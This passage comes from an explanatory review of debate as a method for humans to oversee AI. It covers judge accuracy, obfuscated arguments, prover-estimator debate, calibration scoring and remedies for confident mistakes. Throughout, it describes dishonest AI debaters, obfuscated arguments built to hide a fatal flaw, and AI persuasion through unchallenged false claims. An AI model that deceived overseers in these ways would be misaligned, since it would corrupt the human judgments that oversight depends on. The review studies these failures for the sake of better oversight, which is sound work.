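| Weaker | 20 | −30 | 50 | 57% |
| Stronger | 250 | 50 | 200 | 76% |

A stronger model is better than a weaker one at arguing for the wrong answer, but its advantage is even greater when it argues for the right one, so the judge is right more often. Khan and colleagues found this when they had copies of the same model debate new questions. The higher the debating model's overall rating, the more accurate the AI judge was.

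The study did not establish why the honest side gained more. A likely reason is that the story normally contains more evidence for the correct answer. A more skilled honest debater can find more of that evidence, while a more skilled dishonest debater still has to rely on passages that do not really prove the point. Consistent with this, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and weaker debaters invented or repeated more of their quotations.

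The models' training is another possible reason. Developers had trained them to be honest and helpful, and the researchers noticed they often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Better prompts and more plausible wrong answers reduced the problem, but some of the honest side's advantage may still have come from this training. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work less well with models that readily deceive.

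### Why did better consultants make judges worse?

In consultancy, by contrast, as Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, dishonest consultants improved more than honest ones and the AI judge became less accurate. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so choosing among several drafts improved their arguments for wrong answers more. They did not test this explanation.

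Always believing the consultant makes a judge right only half the time in these experiments, which limits how useful a persuasive consultant can be. In a debate, the two sides cannot both convince the same judge, so when both become more persuasive, the effects partly cancel out, and the verdict depends on how much harder it is to argue for the wrong answer.

There is much less evidence from human judges, but it agrees. Khan and colleagues asked people to judge debates between two less persuasive models, collecting 519 judgments in total across debates and consultancies. Judges were less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, although the questions were different. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were somewhat more accurate with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 and somewhat less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4, but neither difference is statistically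 significant.

Ratings from an AI judge are also an imperfect guide to what persuades people. The two weaker models in the extra experiment had ratings 139 points apart, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. These experiments cover only a limited range of skill, which the researchers produced by choosing among drafts. Longer training against one judge could still lead to the judge hacking described earlier, and accuracy could then fall as persuasiveness rises.

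### Persuading people without an opponent

Recent AI models are much more persuasive than those in the 2024 tournament. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), thousands of people rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters. In another experiment, an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

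The AI persuaders' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited the models to messages as short and slow as those of the human debaters, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

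This is weaker evidence against human judges than it looks, because the task was closer to consultancy than to debate. One persuader argued for one side, and nobody challenged its claims. Participants were also giving their opinion on a policy, so there was no correct answer to find. A persuader that can move opinions further than an expert can may have no advantage against a copy of itself with the same word limit and access to evidence.

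The results show how much a judge depends on the honest debater. If people cannot recognise false claims by themselves, the honest debater has to identify the ones that matter and explain why they are false, and the judge has to follow the explanation. A word limit restricts both how many claims a debater can make and how many the opponent can answer. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test replies from a second AI model, so their experiments don't show whether such replies would be enough to protect people from persuasive false claims.

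### Flaws that nobody can find

In the cases so far, the honest debater could in principle have won by finding the right quotation or explaining it better. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a problem that extra care would not solve. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers had no solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments.

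The problem comes from breaking long arguments into parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters need to do this. An AI system may have a short argument that only another AI system can check, but a version simple enough for a person to check would be far too long to write out. The debaters can examine only one part at each step, so the honest debater has to know which part is false.

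An honest debater can know that a number is not prime without knowing its factors. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test can show both debaters that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. To support this, the debater splits the range into ten equal intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, since the smaller of the two primes must lie in one of the intervals, but neither debater knows which claim it is.

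The honest debater can only guess which of the ten intervals contains the factor, with a 10% chance of being right. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits that interval into ten more, and the honest debater has to guess again. The chance of guessing correctly twice is 1 in 100, and six times is one in a million. After one wrong guess, the debaters are arguing about an interval that contains no factor, so the judge can check the final claim perfectly and still award the debate to the dishonest side.

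A judge who rejects every argument that is too long to check in full will also reject correct ones. If the number really were prime, an honest debater could divide up the range in the same way, and the opponent would also fail to find a factor. The two debates would look the same to the judge, so accepting such arguments would reward obfuscation.

In this example, a judge who understood the quick test could rely on it and ignore the intervals. The difficult cases are those in which the judge can't understand the debaters' reasons for doubting an argument. Hidden-text experiments probably won't show how common such cases are, because an honest debater can reread a short story and look for the passage that settles the question.

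### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing what each debater has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

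In the prime-number example, the estimator can assign a 100% probability that the number is not prime and, for each interval, a 90% probability that it contains no factor. These estimates are consistent because one of the ten intervals must contain the factor, and the estimator gives each the same 10% chance.

A dishonest prover now has to find a mistake in these estimates. Suppose it picks an interval and says that 90% is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, it gains 0.1 points if the interval contains no factor and loses 0.9 points if it does. A prover that cannot locate the factor is in the first situation nine times out of ten, so its average gain is

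0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. A dishonest prover can no longer benefit from a flaw that neither side can find. In the full procedure, the prover breaks the chosen claim down again and the estimator gives new probabilities, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. But the computation in their proof grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step, so the prover has to break each claim into only a few smaller ones.

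To win, an honest prover must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the majority. A proof of 1,000 steps is more fragile because every step has to be right. Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error, because there could be exactly one bad step that is equally likely to be any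 of the 1,000. A dishonest estimator could therefore defeat a correct proof by expressing 0.1% doubt about every step.

The procedure therefore rejects some correct arguments, but it stops a dishonest prover from winning even when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a correct argument safer than accepting a wrong one. The procedure may still reject many of the long technical arguments people most need help with, unless the prover can find a more stable way to make the same case.

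The result for prover-estimator debate is mathematical, not experimental. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly in an earlier version. The theorem assumes that the human judge answers correctly when the debate reaches a claim small enough to check. But human judges in the hidden-text experiments sometimes misread the question or overlooked a clear argument, and prover-estimator debate does not correct such mistakes.

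## How should judges state their confidence, and does it match their accuracy?

Judges should state how probable they think each answer is, and experimenters should score them so that they expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs. In the four debate experiments that recorded confidence, more confident judges were right more often, but in three of them the most confident judges were wrong more often than their confidence implied. Judges were better calibrated after a debate than after a consultancy, though much of this may be because they were right more often.

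### What a verdict leaves out

A judge who is 51% sure of an answer gives the same verdict as one who is 99% sure, but someone who has to act on the verdict needs to know how sure the judge is. Suppose that using a correct answer saves a company one day of work and using a wrong answer wastes nine. The company breaks even when the answer has a 90% chance of being correct, so it should act only on the verdict of the judge who is 99% sure.

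Probabilities also let researchers measure what happens during a debate. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their credences before the debate and after every round. They then calculated how much the judge had learned, in bits, as

log₂(final credence in the correct answer / initial credence in the correct answer).

A judge whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 50% to 80% gains 0.68 bits, while a judge whose confidence in it falls from 50% to 20% loses 1.32 bits. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in debates between people and 0.01 bits per round in consultancies with people. Accuracy alone (84% in debates and 74% in consultancies) would not have shown such a large difference in how quickly judges learned.

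### Why honest reporting gives the best score

A judge who wants to look decisive may report 99% while privately feeling 80% sure. To discourage this, Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The score is never above zero. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct. A judge who gives 99% to the correct answer scores −0.01. A judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer has left only 1% for the correct one and scores −6.64, which is more than the 50% judge loses in six debates.

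To see why honesty pays, suppose a judge's true credence in answer A is q, but the judge reports r. The judge expects A to be correct with probability q, so the expected score is

q log₂(r) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r).

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is proportional to (q − r) / (r(1 − r)). The expected score therefore rises until r reaches q and falls after that, so it is highest when the judge reports exactly q. A judge who is 80% sure expects a score of −0.72 for reporting 80%, −0.92 for reporting 95% and −0.85 for reporting 60%.

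This makes the logarithmic score a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one because no other report does equally well. Michael and colleagues prove this by showing that the expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and reported probabilities. This standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is zero only when they are identical. The penalty for extra rounds does not affect the proof, since it applies whatever the judge reports.

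Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the experimenters had awarded p points. A judge who was 80% sure would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for reporting 80%, but 0.8 points for claiming to be certain, so judges would learn to exaggerate their confidence.

The logarithmic score also shows what overconfidence costs. Take a judge who is right 88% of the time and reports 97% in every debate. The average score is

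0.88 × log₂(0.97) + 0.12 × log₂(0.03) = −0.65.

If the same judge reported 88% every time, the average would be −0.53. The verdicts are the same, so only the stated confidence explains the difference. At 99.9% confidence, the average would drop to −1.20, which is worse than if the judge had answered 50% every time.

### How the score worked in practice

Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for each extra round, because debaters could otherwise have kept quoting until the judge had seen the whole story. They kept the penalty small. They calculated that for a judge at 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty even if it raised the judge's confidence by only two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing, which they had not allowed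 for when setting the penalty.

While judges chose their probabilities, the screen showed the score they would get if each answer were correct, so they did not have to calculate logarithms.

The leaderboard ranked judges by their average score, which can weaken the incentive to be honest. Honest reporting maximizes a judge's expected score, but a judge who only wants to finish first might gamble on extreme probabilities. This works less well the more debates each person judges, because luck tends to even out.

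Only the final credence counted towards the score, although the debaters could see and respond to the earlier ones. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misreport the earlier credences either. But a judge could pretend to be undecided halfway through to make both debaters work harder, without losing points.

### The Brier score

The other scoring rule used in this research is the Brier score. For a choice between two answers, it is (1 − p)², where p is again the judge's credence in the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1.

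The Brier score is also strictly proper. A judge with true credence q who reports r expects to score q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The report affects just the second term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when r equals q.

The two rules treat confident mistakes very differently.

| Credence in the correct answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | −0.15 | 0.01 |
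| 70% | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 30% | −1.74 | 0.49 |
| 10% | −3.32 | 0.81 |
| 1% | −6.64 | 0.98 |

Putting 99% instead of 90% on the wrong answer doubles a judge's loss under the logarithmic score but raises it by only about a fifth under the Brier score. If the judge who is right 88% of the time reports 97% confidence instead of 88%, the average logarithmic score gets 22% worse, while the average Brier score gets only 8% worse, rising from 0.106 to 0.114.

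If confident mistakes are the main worry, the logarithmic score seems better. But a few extreme answers can dominate a judge's average, and some of these may be slips. Khan and colleagues found that in 4% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had meant to choose the other answer. Such a slip at 99.9% confidence carries a penalty of about ten points under the logarithmic score, compared with at most one under the Brier score.

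### Measuring calibration

A scoring rule combines two things, how often the judge is right and how well the judge's confidence fits. To look at the fit separately, researchers use the expected calibration error. They group judgments into ranges of confidence, usually ten percentage points wide, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each range. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to ranges that contain more judgments. For ranges numbered b, with n_b of the N judgments in each, the formula is

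expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|.

Here is an invented judge who has decided 50 debates:

| Range of confidence | Judgments | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 10 | 65% | 7 (70%) | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 15 | 85% | 12 (80%) | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 25 | 97% | 21 (84%) | 13 points |

The expected calibration error is (10 × 5 + 15 × 5 + 25 × 13) / 50 = 9 points, or 0.09. This average doesn't show that the judge is slightly underconfident in the lowest range and badly overconfident in the highest.

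Expected calibration error is also not a proper scoring rule. The judge in the table is right 80% of the time overall and could reduce the error to zero by reporting 80% confidence in every debate.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Even if the answers a judge gives with 65% confidence each have exactly a 65% chance of being right, the judge can't get 6.5 out of ten right. With 100 to 150 judgments spread evenly between 50% and 100% confidence, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated judge a calibration error of about 0.06 or 0.07.

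### Judges of human debaters

The fullest results come from Michael and colleagues.

| Who argued | Procedure | Accuracy | Average score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were best calibrated after debates between people. In the other three conditions they were right at least 74% of the time, yet their average score was below −1. Michael and colleagues point out that these judges would have scored higher, on average, by answering 50% at the start and ending the session there.

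The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. In consultancies with people, which lasted four rounds on average, it lowered judges' scores by at most about 0.2 points, so they would have scored below −1 even without it. The rest came from confident mistakes. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 91% confidence scores about the same as one who always reports 50%.

Even in debates between people, judges lost points by being too sure. Without the penalty for extra rounds, their average score would have been roughly −0.8. If they had given the same verdicts but reported 84% confidence every time, it would have been −0.63. The judges' confidence contained some information about which verdicts were right, but their overconfidence lost them more points than that information gained them. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few of them could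 account for much of the difference.

Judges were overconfident mainly at the top of the scale. Michael and colleagues also drew calibration curves using the credences from every round, so that they had enough data in each range. Between 90% and 100%, judges were overconfident in all four conditions. Below 90%, they were underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with people. Final judgments in debates between people were also overconfident at the top of the scale, where 88% of those made with at least 95% confidence were correct.

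The curves also show why a low calibration error can be misleading. Across all rounds, judges had a lower error in debates between copies of GPT-4 than in the other three conditions. This was partly because GPT-4 told them so little that in many rounds they stayed between 50% and 60%, where they were better calibrated than elsewhere.

### Judges of AI debaters on the same kind of question

Khan and colleagues also found that judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, as measured by the Brier score. But after debates their judges were underconfident.

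We can estimate the size of this underconfidence from the published figures. In static debates, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were correct, which is close to the 95% maximum confidence the scale allowed. Overall accuracy was 88%, so judges were right about 77% of the time on the 35% of verdicts they gave with less than 75% confidence.

Calibration also varied less between judges after debates than after consultancies. The large differences after consultancies came from cases with a dishonest consultant, who fooled some judges much more badly than others.

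GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when Khan and colleagues had it judge the same transcripts. It sometimes gave one answer more than 98% confidence, then gave the other more than 98% when the researchers swapped the labels A and B. The human judges' doubts were a better guide to when they might be wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing them with an AI judge, even one whose verdicts look equally good.

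### Judges of real-world claims

In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues report a final Brier score of 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% would have scored 0.25. Debate judges did slightly better than that, and consultancy judges did considerably worse, even though they were right 60% of the time. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they claimed more than 80% confidence.

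Here too, judges would have scored better by stating their average accuracy as their confidence every time. Debate judges were right 70% of the time, so this would have given them a Brier score of 0.21.

The gap in Brier scores between debate and consultancy is not good evidence that debate made judges better at knowing when they were right. If every judge had reported 85% confidence every time, their Brier scores would have been 0.232 after debates, where they were right 70% of the time, and 0.303 after consultancies, where they were right 60% of the time. That difference would account for most of the actual gap. The same reasoning applies to the other experiments, because overconfident judges become better calibrated when their accuracy rises and their confidence doesn't.

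Some of debate's benefit seems to involve judges' confidence. Rahman and colleagues looked at judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 who gave the wrong answer both before and after the arguments. Their confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate, a statistically significant difference. Having an opponent seems to have limited the growth of misplaced confidence, but it did not prevent it.

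The researchers also scored confidence as positive when the judge was right and negative when the judge was wrong. Debate raised this score by about 15 points in both belief groups. Consultancy lowered it by 12.6 points among mainstream judges (p = 0.05) and raised it by 6.9 points among sceptics, though the rise could easily be due to chance.

Judges' confidence before a debate poorly predicted their accuracy after it. Judges who began with confidence below 40 out of 100 got 76.7% of their final answers right, compared with 70.7% for those who began above 70. The first group covers only about 30 debates, too few to conclude that less confident judges are more accurate. Anyone who wants to use a judge's confidence should ask for it after the debate.

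Carro and colleagues asked whether judges who were more confident after debates on unfamiliar technology were right more often. They pooled judgments from people who had decided alone and people in the group-discussion condition.

| Confidence after the debate | Correct |
|---|---|
| Any | 61.3% |
| 75 or more out of 100 | 74.0% |
| 85 or more out of 100 | 75.0% |

The most confident group made up 27.6% of the judgments. The rest were correct only about 56% of the time, so higher confidence did go with higher accuracy. Above a rating of 75, however, accuracy barely rose with confidence. If ratings of 85 or more were treated as probabilities, at least 85% of those answers should have been correct, but a quarter were wrong.

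These figures are consistent with a sample of 217 judgments, including 60 in the most confident group, of which 45 (75%) were correct. The 95% confidence interval for that group's accuracy is about 63% to 84%, so its true accuracy could be much closer to the stated confidence than 75% is.

### Can the experiments be compared?

Judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy in all three experiments that published a comparison. In the three experiments that reported accuracy at high confidence, confident verdicts were more accurate than the average verdict.

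| Experiment | Confidence scale | All verdicts correct | Confident verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Probability of each answer | 84% | 88% (95% or more) |
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | 5% to 95% | 88% | 94% (75% or more) |
| Carro and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 61% | 75% (85 or more) |

Confident judgments were wrong about a quarter less often in the first experiment, half as often in the second and about a third less often in the third. The experiments used different cut-offs for confidence, so these figures do not show which group of judges best gauged its own accuracy.

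The confidence scales did not mean the same thing in every study. On a probability scale for two answers, 50% means that the judge has no idea. Carro and colleagues labelled 0 "not at all confident" and 100 "extremely confident", so a judge who was guessing could reasonably have chosen 0, 50 or something in between. Rahman and colleagues also used a scale from 0 to 100, and some of their judges rated their confidence in their answers below 40. If those ratings were probabilities, the judges would have thought the other answer more likely. Calibration figures from such scales treat ratings as probabilities, which the judges may not have intended. Comparisons between debate and consultancy within one experiment are safer, because both groups used the same scale.

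The 95% limit on confidence probably affected the results of Khan and colleagues too. Their judges could not be wrong at 99% confidence, the mistake that lost the judges of human debaters so many points. The limit would also have made a judge who felt certain and was right every time look underconfident.

Incentives and feedback also differed. At high confidence, the judges of Michael and colleagues were overconfident even though they had a leaderboard and feedback after every debate, while those of Khan and colleagues, who had no continuing feedback, were underconfident. The scale, the debaters and the questions changed as well, so this does not show that scores and feedback are useless. A separate question is whether training in calibration would help judges on subjects they had not practised.

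Across the four experiments, judges were underconfident where they were most accurate (88%), overconfident only at the top of the scale where they were slightly less accurate (84%), and clearly overconfident where they were right 70% or 61% of the time. This pattern would appear if people reported about the same confidence however hard the questions were. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but the possibility is worrying for AI oversight, because people will most need help with questions harder than these.

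### What a confident mistake does to training

In AI training, the judge's stated probability can determine how strongly the debaters are rewarded. Michael and colleagues scored each of their human debaters by log₂ of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. If developers used the same score to train AI debaters, the rewards would look like this:

| Judge's credence in the correct answer | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Honest debater's lead |
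|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | 6.63 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | 2.00 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | −2.32 | −0.32 | −2.00 |
| 1% | −6.64 | −0.01 | −6.63 |

A judge who cannot decide and reports 50% gives neither debater an advantage, so the debate teaches the models nothing about honesty but does no harm. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer gives the dishonest debater an advantage large enough to cancel three correct verdicts at 80% confidence.

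If confident mistakes were scattered at random, training could still work, because the judge who is right 88% of the time and always reports 97% would give the honest debater a large lead on average. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose a certain kind of misleading argument fools this judge in 70% of the debates where it appears. At 97% confidence, a dishonest debater who uses it gains an average lead of 2.0 points per debate, and training will make the argument more common. If the judge noticed that such arguments were hard to assess and reported only 55%, the average lead would fall to 0.12 points, even though the judge would choose the wrong answer just as often.

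Underconfidence also harms training. When a judge who could justifiably report 94% reports 80%, the honest debater's lead falls from 4.0 points to 2.0. Developers can make up for the weaker training signal by running more debates, but more debates won't correct a signal that favors the wrong debater.

All this assumes that training uses the probabilities. If developers record only who won, a hesitant mistake counts as much as a confident one. Developers can also use stated doubt outside the reward, by setting uncertain verdicts aside or having someone check them. Confident mistakes look the same as confident correct verdicts, so developers have no reason to check them.

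Michael and colleagues hope that if judges state their uncertainty, debate will "fail gracefully" when the arguments are too complicated for them to follow. This depends on judges recognising when they have not understood, and the researchers acknowledge that good calibration at high confidence remains difficult.

Miscalibration could also spread from human judges to AI ones. People cannot judge every debate in a long training run, so Michael and colleagues propose training an AI judge on human judgments and using it to reward the debaters. The AI judge could learn to predict correct answers only on questions that someone has already settled. On other questions it would have to learn from the credences that people gave, and if they had reported 97% for a wrong answer, it would learn to report 97% in similar debates that no person reads.

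## What reduces confident mistakes?

Human judges gave fewer wrong answers when they had a strong incentive to abstain, but they also gave fewer correct ones. Combining several judges' votes may help slightly. Letting judges question the debaters made no measurable difference, and discussion made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Other remedies are still only proposals, including the main one for mistakes that many judges share.

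### Requiring another round

In the study by Michael and colleagues, eight of the 24 misjudged debates between people ended either after one round or as soon as the judge had switched sides. The software could prevent this by keeping a debate open until each debater had replied to the other at least once, and by adding a round whenever the judge's preferred answer had just changed, so that the debaters could respond to the judge's new reasoning.

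No experiment seems to have compared human judges who had to follow such rules with judges who could stop freely. If another round had corrected all eight mistakes without changing any correct verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. The real benefit would probably be smaller. In later experiments, judges who had to sit through three full rounds were still wrong in 12% of the debates about stories and 30% of those about COVID-19.

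The closest thing to a test is the counter-argument experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which judges had to answer twice. When the bonuses strongly favoured abstaining, judges were correct on 60.6% of questions after the opening arguments and 64.7% after the counter-arguments. Wrong answers stayed at 13.3%, so judges decided more questions without making more mistakes. But almost the same thing happened on questions where judges saw no arguments, with correct answers rising from 63.3% to 66.7% and wrong answers staying at 13.7%. Extra time or extra snippets may therefore have helped more than the counter-arguments did. When the incentive to abstain was weaker, answering a second time made no difference.

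### Letting judges abstain

Judges who are allowed to abstain need a reason to do it at the right time. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses w points, and abstaining earns nothing. A judge with credence p in an answer expects to gain

p − w(1 − p)

points by giving it. This is positive only when p is greater than w / (1 + w). With a penalty of 1.5 points, judges should abstain when they are less than 60% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, when they are less than 75% sure.

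The bonuses in the counter-argument experiment created the same two thresholds. Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold from 60% to 75% because judges had reported more confidence than expected, and they reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

After this change, judges who had read both rounds of arguments answered fewer questions incorrectly (13.3% instead of 20.7%) but also fewer correctly (64.7% instead of 72.2%). They lost about one correct answer for each mistake they avoided, which suggests that they mostly abstained on questions where they would have done no better than guessing.

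Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how many points a mistake loses. If a mistake loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the two thresholds are about equally good. If it loses three times as many, judges score 72.2 − 3 × 20.7 ≈ 10 points per 100 questions at the lower threshold and 64.7 − 3 × 13.3 ≈ 25 at the higher one. On questions without arguments, judges lost more correct answers by being cautious, about two for each mistake they avoided.

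The evidence for this benefit is limited. The same 16 judges worked under the lower threshold first, so practice or the reminder may have changed their behaviour as much as the bonuses did. The new incentives had a statistically significant effect on judges' ratings (p < 0.01), which combined their choice of answer with their confidence, but not on the accuracy of the answers they gave. Judges were confidently wrong more often with arguments than without them at the lower threshold, but slightly less often at the higher one.

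Researchers can also let judges answer every question and later set aside the less confident verdicts. The share of questions this leaves undecided varies widely between studies. Carro and colleagues would have had to set aside almost three-quarters of the verdicts to reach 75% accuracy, while Khan and colleagues could have reached 94% by setting aside about a third of the verdicts on static debates.

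Another drawback of abstention is that it leaves the hardest questions unanswered, and these may be the ones people most need help with. It also gives a dishonest debater that cannot win a reason to confuse the judge, since an abstention is better for the debater than a loss.

### Letting judges ask questions

Being able to ask questions did not make Khan and colleagues' human judges significantly more accurate, though asking about a doubtful point might help a judge avoid some mistakes. One possible reason is that both debaters learn what the judge doubts, so the dishonest one can address it too. Early trials by Michael and colleagues suggest that questions may matter more in debates between people.

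Letting judges ask questions does not by itself prevent overconfidence. In the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, judges questioned the consultant over three rounds. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but they became no more accurate. Judges who read a debate could not ask questions, yet their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved.

Judges could also question a reliable source instead of the debaters. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports that this made AI judges worse when they could check only a few facts. The larger of two AI judges sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates when it could ask no questions. This rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two, and was still 5.3% with five. The judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but that test had only 39 debates. The smaller judge also did worse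 with a few questions than with none.

Perhaps a judge that confirms one minor fact becomes too willing to believe the rest of that debater's case. People might make the same mistake, but this experiment had no human judges.

### Choosing better judges

Some judges are much more accurate than others, so choosing the best ones is an obvious remedy. Several experimenters have selected their judges, but none reports how selected and unselected judges compare on the same debates, so we do not know how much selection helps.

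What the selection measures also matters. In their pilot, Parrish and colleagues ranked judges by the answers they gave after seeing the story, which may have favoured people who were good at searching a story quickly over those better at weighing arguments.

Khan and colleagues selected judges partly by how often they agreed with the others. This method can be used when nobody knows the right answers, but if most judges make the same mistake, it removes the judges who avoid it.

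Selecting judges by their results and then quoting those same results overstates the judges' accuracy. Suppose 32 judges all have a true accuracy of 75%, and each decides 20 debates. The top half will average about 82% because some judges will be lucky, but the same people will average about 75% on new debates.

Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting judges in the pilot and measuring their accuracy later. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, but they were singled out because of those same results, so their record may overstate their accuracy. If both had a true accuracy of 95%, they would still have had a 16% chance of getting all 36 right.

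Selecting judges by their calibration may reduce confident mistakes. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using methods from cognitive science to measure how well each judge's confidence tracks their accuracy. Researchers have not tested this proposal, and it would require many verdicts from each judge, because even a perfectly calibrated judge can look overconfident in a small sample. A judge who is correctly 95% confident in each of 20 debates still has about a one in 13 chance of getting three or more wrong.

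### Combining several judges' votes

Another approach is to have several people judge the same debate and take a vote. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose five judges decide independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

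If five judges decide independently and each is right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 76% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 41% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Adding judges strengthens both effects. With 101 judges, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time in the first case and about 16% in the second.

Carro and colleagues simulated voting among human judges. After the experiment, they sorted 216 people who had judged debates alone into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read the same debate, and treated their answers as votes. They counted the votes once with equal weight and once weighted by confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 could outvote two with 40 and 30.

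| Voting method | Groups correct before the debate | Groups correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 43.1% (31 of 72) | 62.5% (45 of 72) |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 of 72) | 65.3% (47 of 72) |

Both improvements are statistically significant (p = .028), but they measure how much the debate helped the groups, not how much better a group is than one judge. After a debate, single judges were correct 58.6% of the time across all three debate conditions. Group voting was about four points better than this with equal votes and seven points better with weighted votes.

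The four-point advantage is close to what Condorcet's reasoning predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time should reach about 63%. But 72 groups are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for the weighted result runs from about 54% to 76%. Weighting changed the total by just two groups, so there is little evidence that it helps.

The results also depended heavily on the judges' initial beliefs. The next table separates people who began with the true general position on a technology from those who began with the false one. It classifies each group by the belief that most members held.

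| Initial general belief | Single judges after the debate | Groups with equal votes | Groups with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 83% | 86% |
| False | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Voting helped only the groups that were already likely to be right. These made up half of all groups because the researchers had balanced the beliefs. On a question where most people share a misconception, a vote could be less accurate than a single judge.

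### Letting judges discuss the debate

In one condition of the same study, groups of two to four judges exchanged messages about the debate for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Of the 127 judges, six corrected a wrong answer and seven abandoned a right one, so accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). But average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

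In the other condition, each judge had a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. Discussion of this kind looks like a bad way to reduce confident mistakes, because judges became more certain whether or not they had good reason to.

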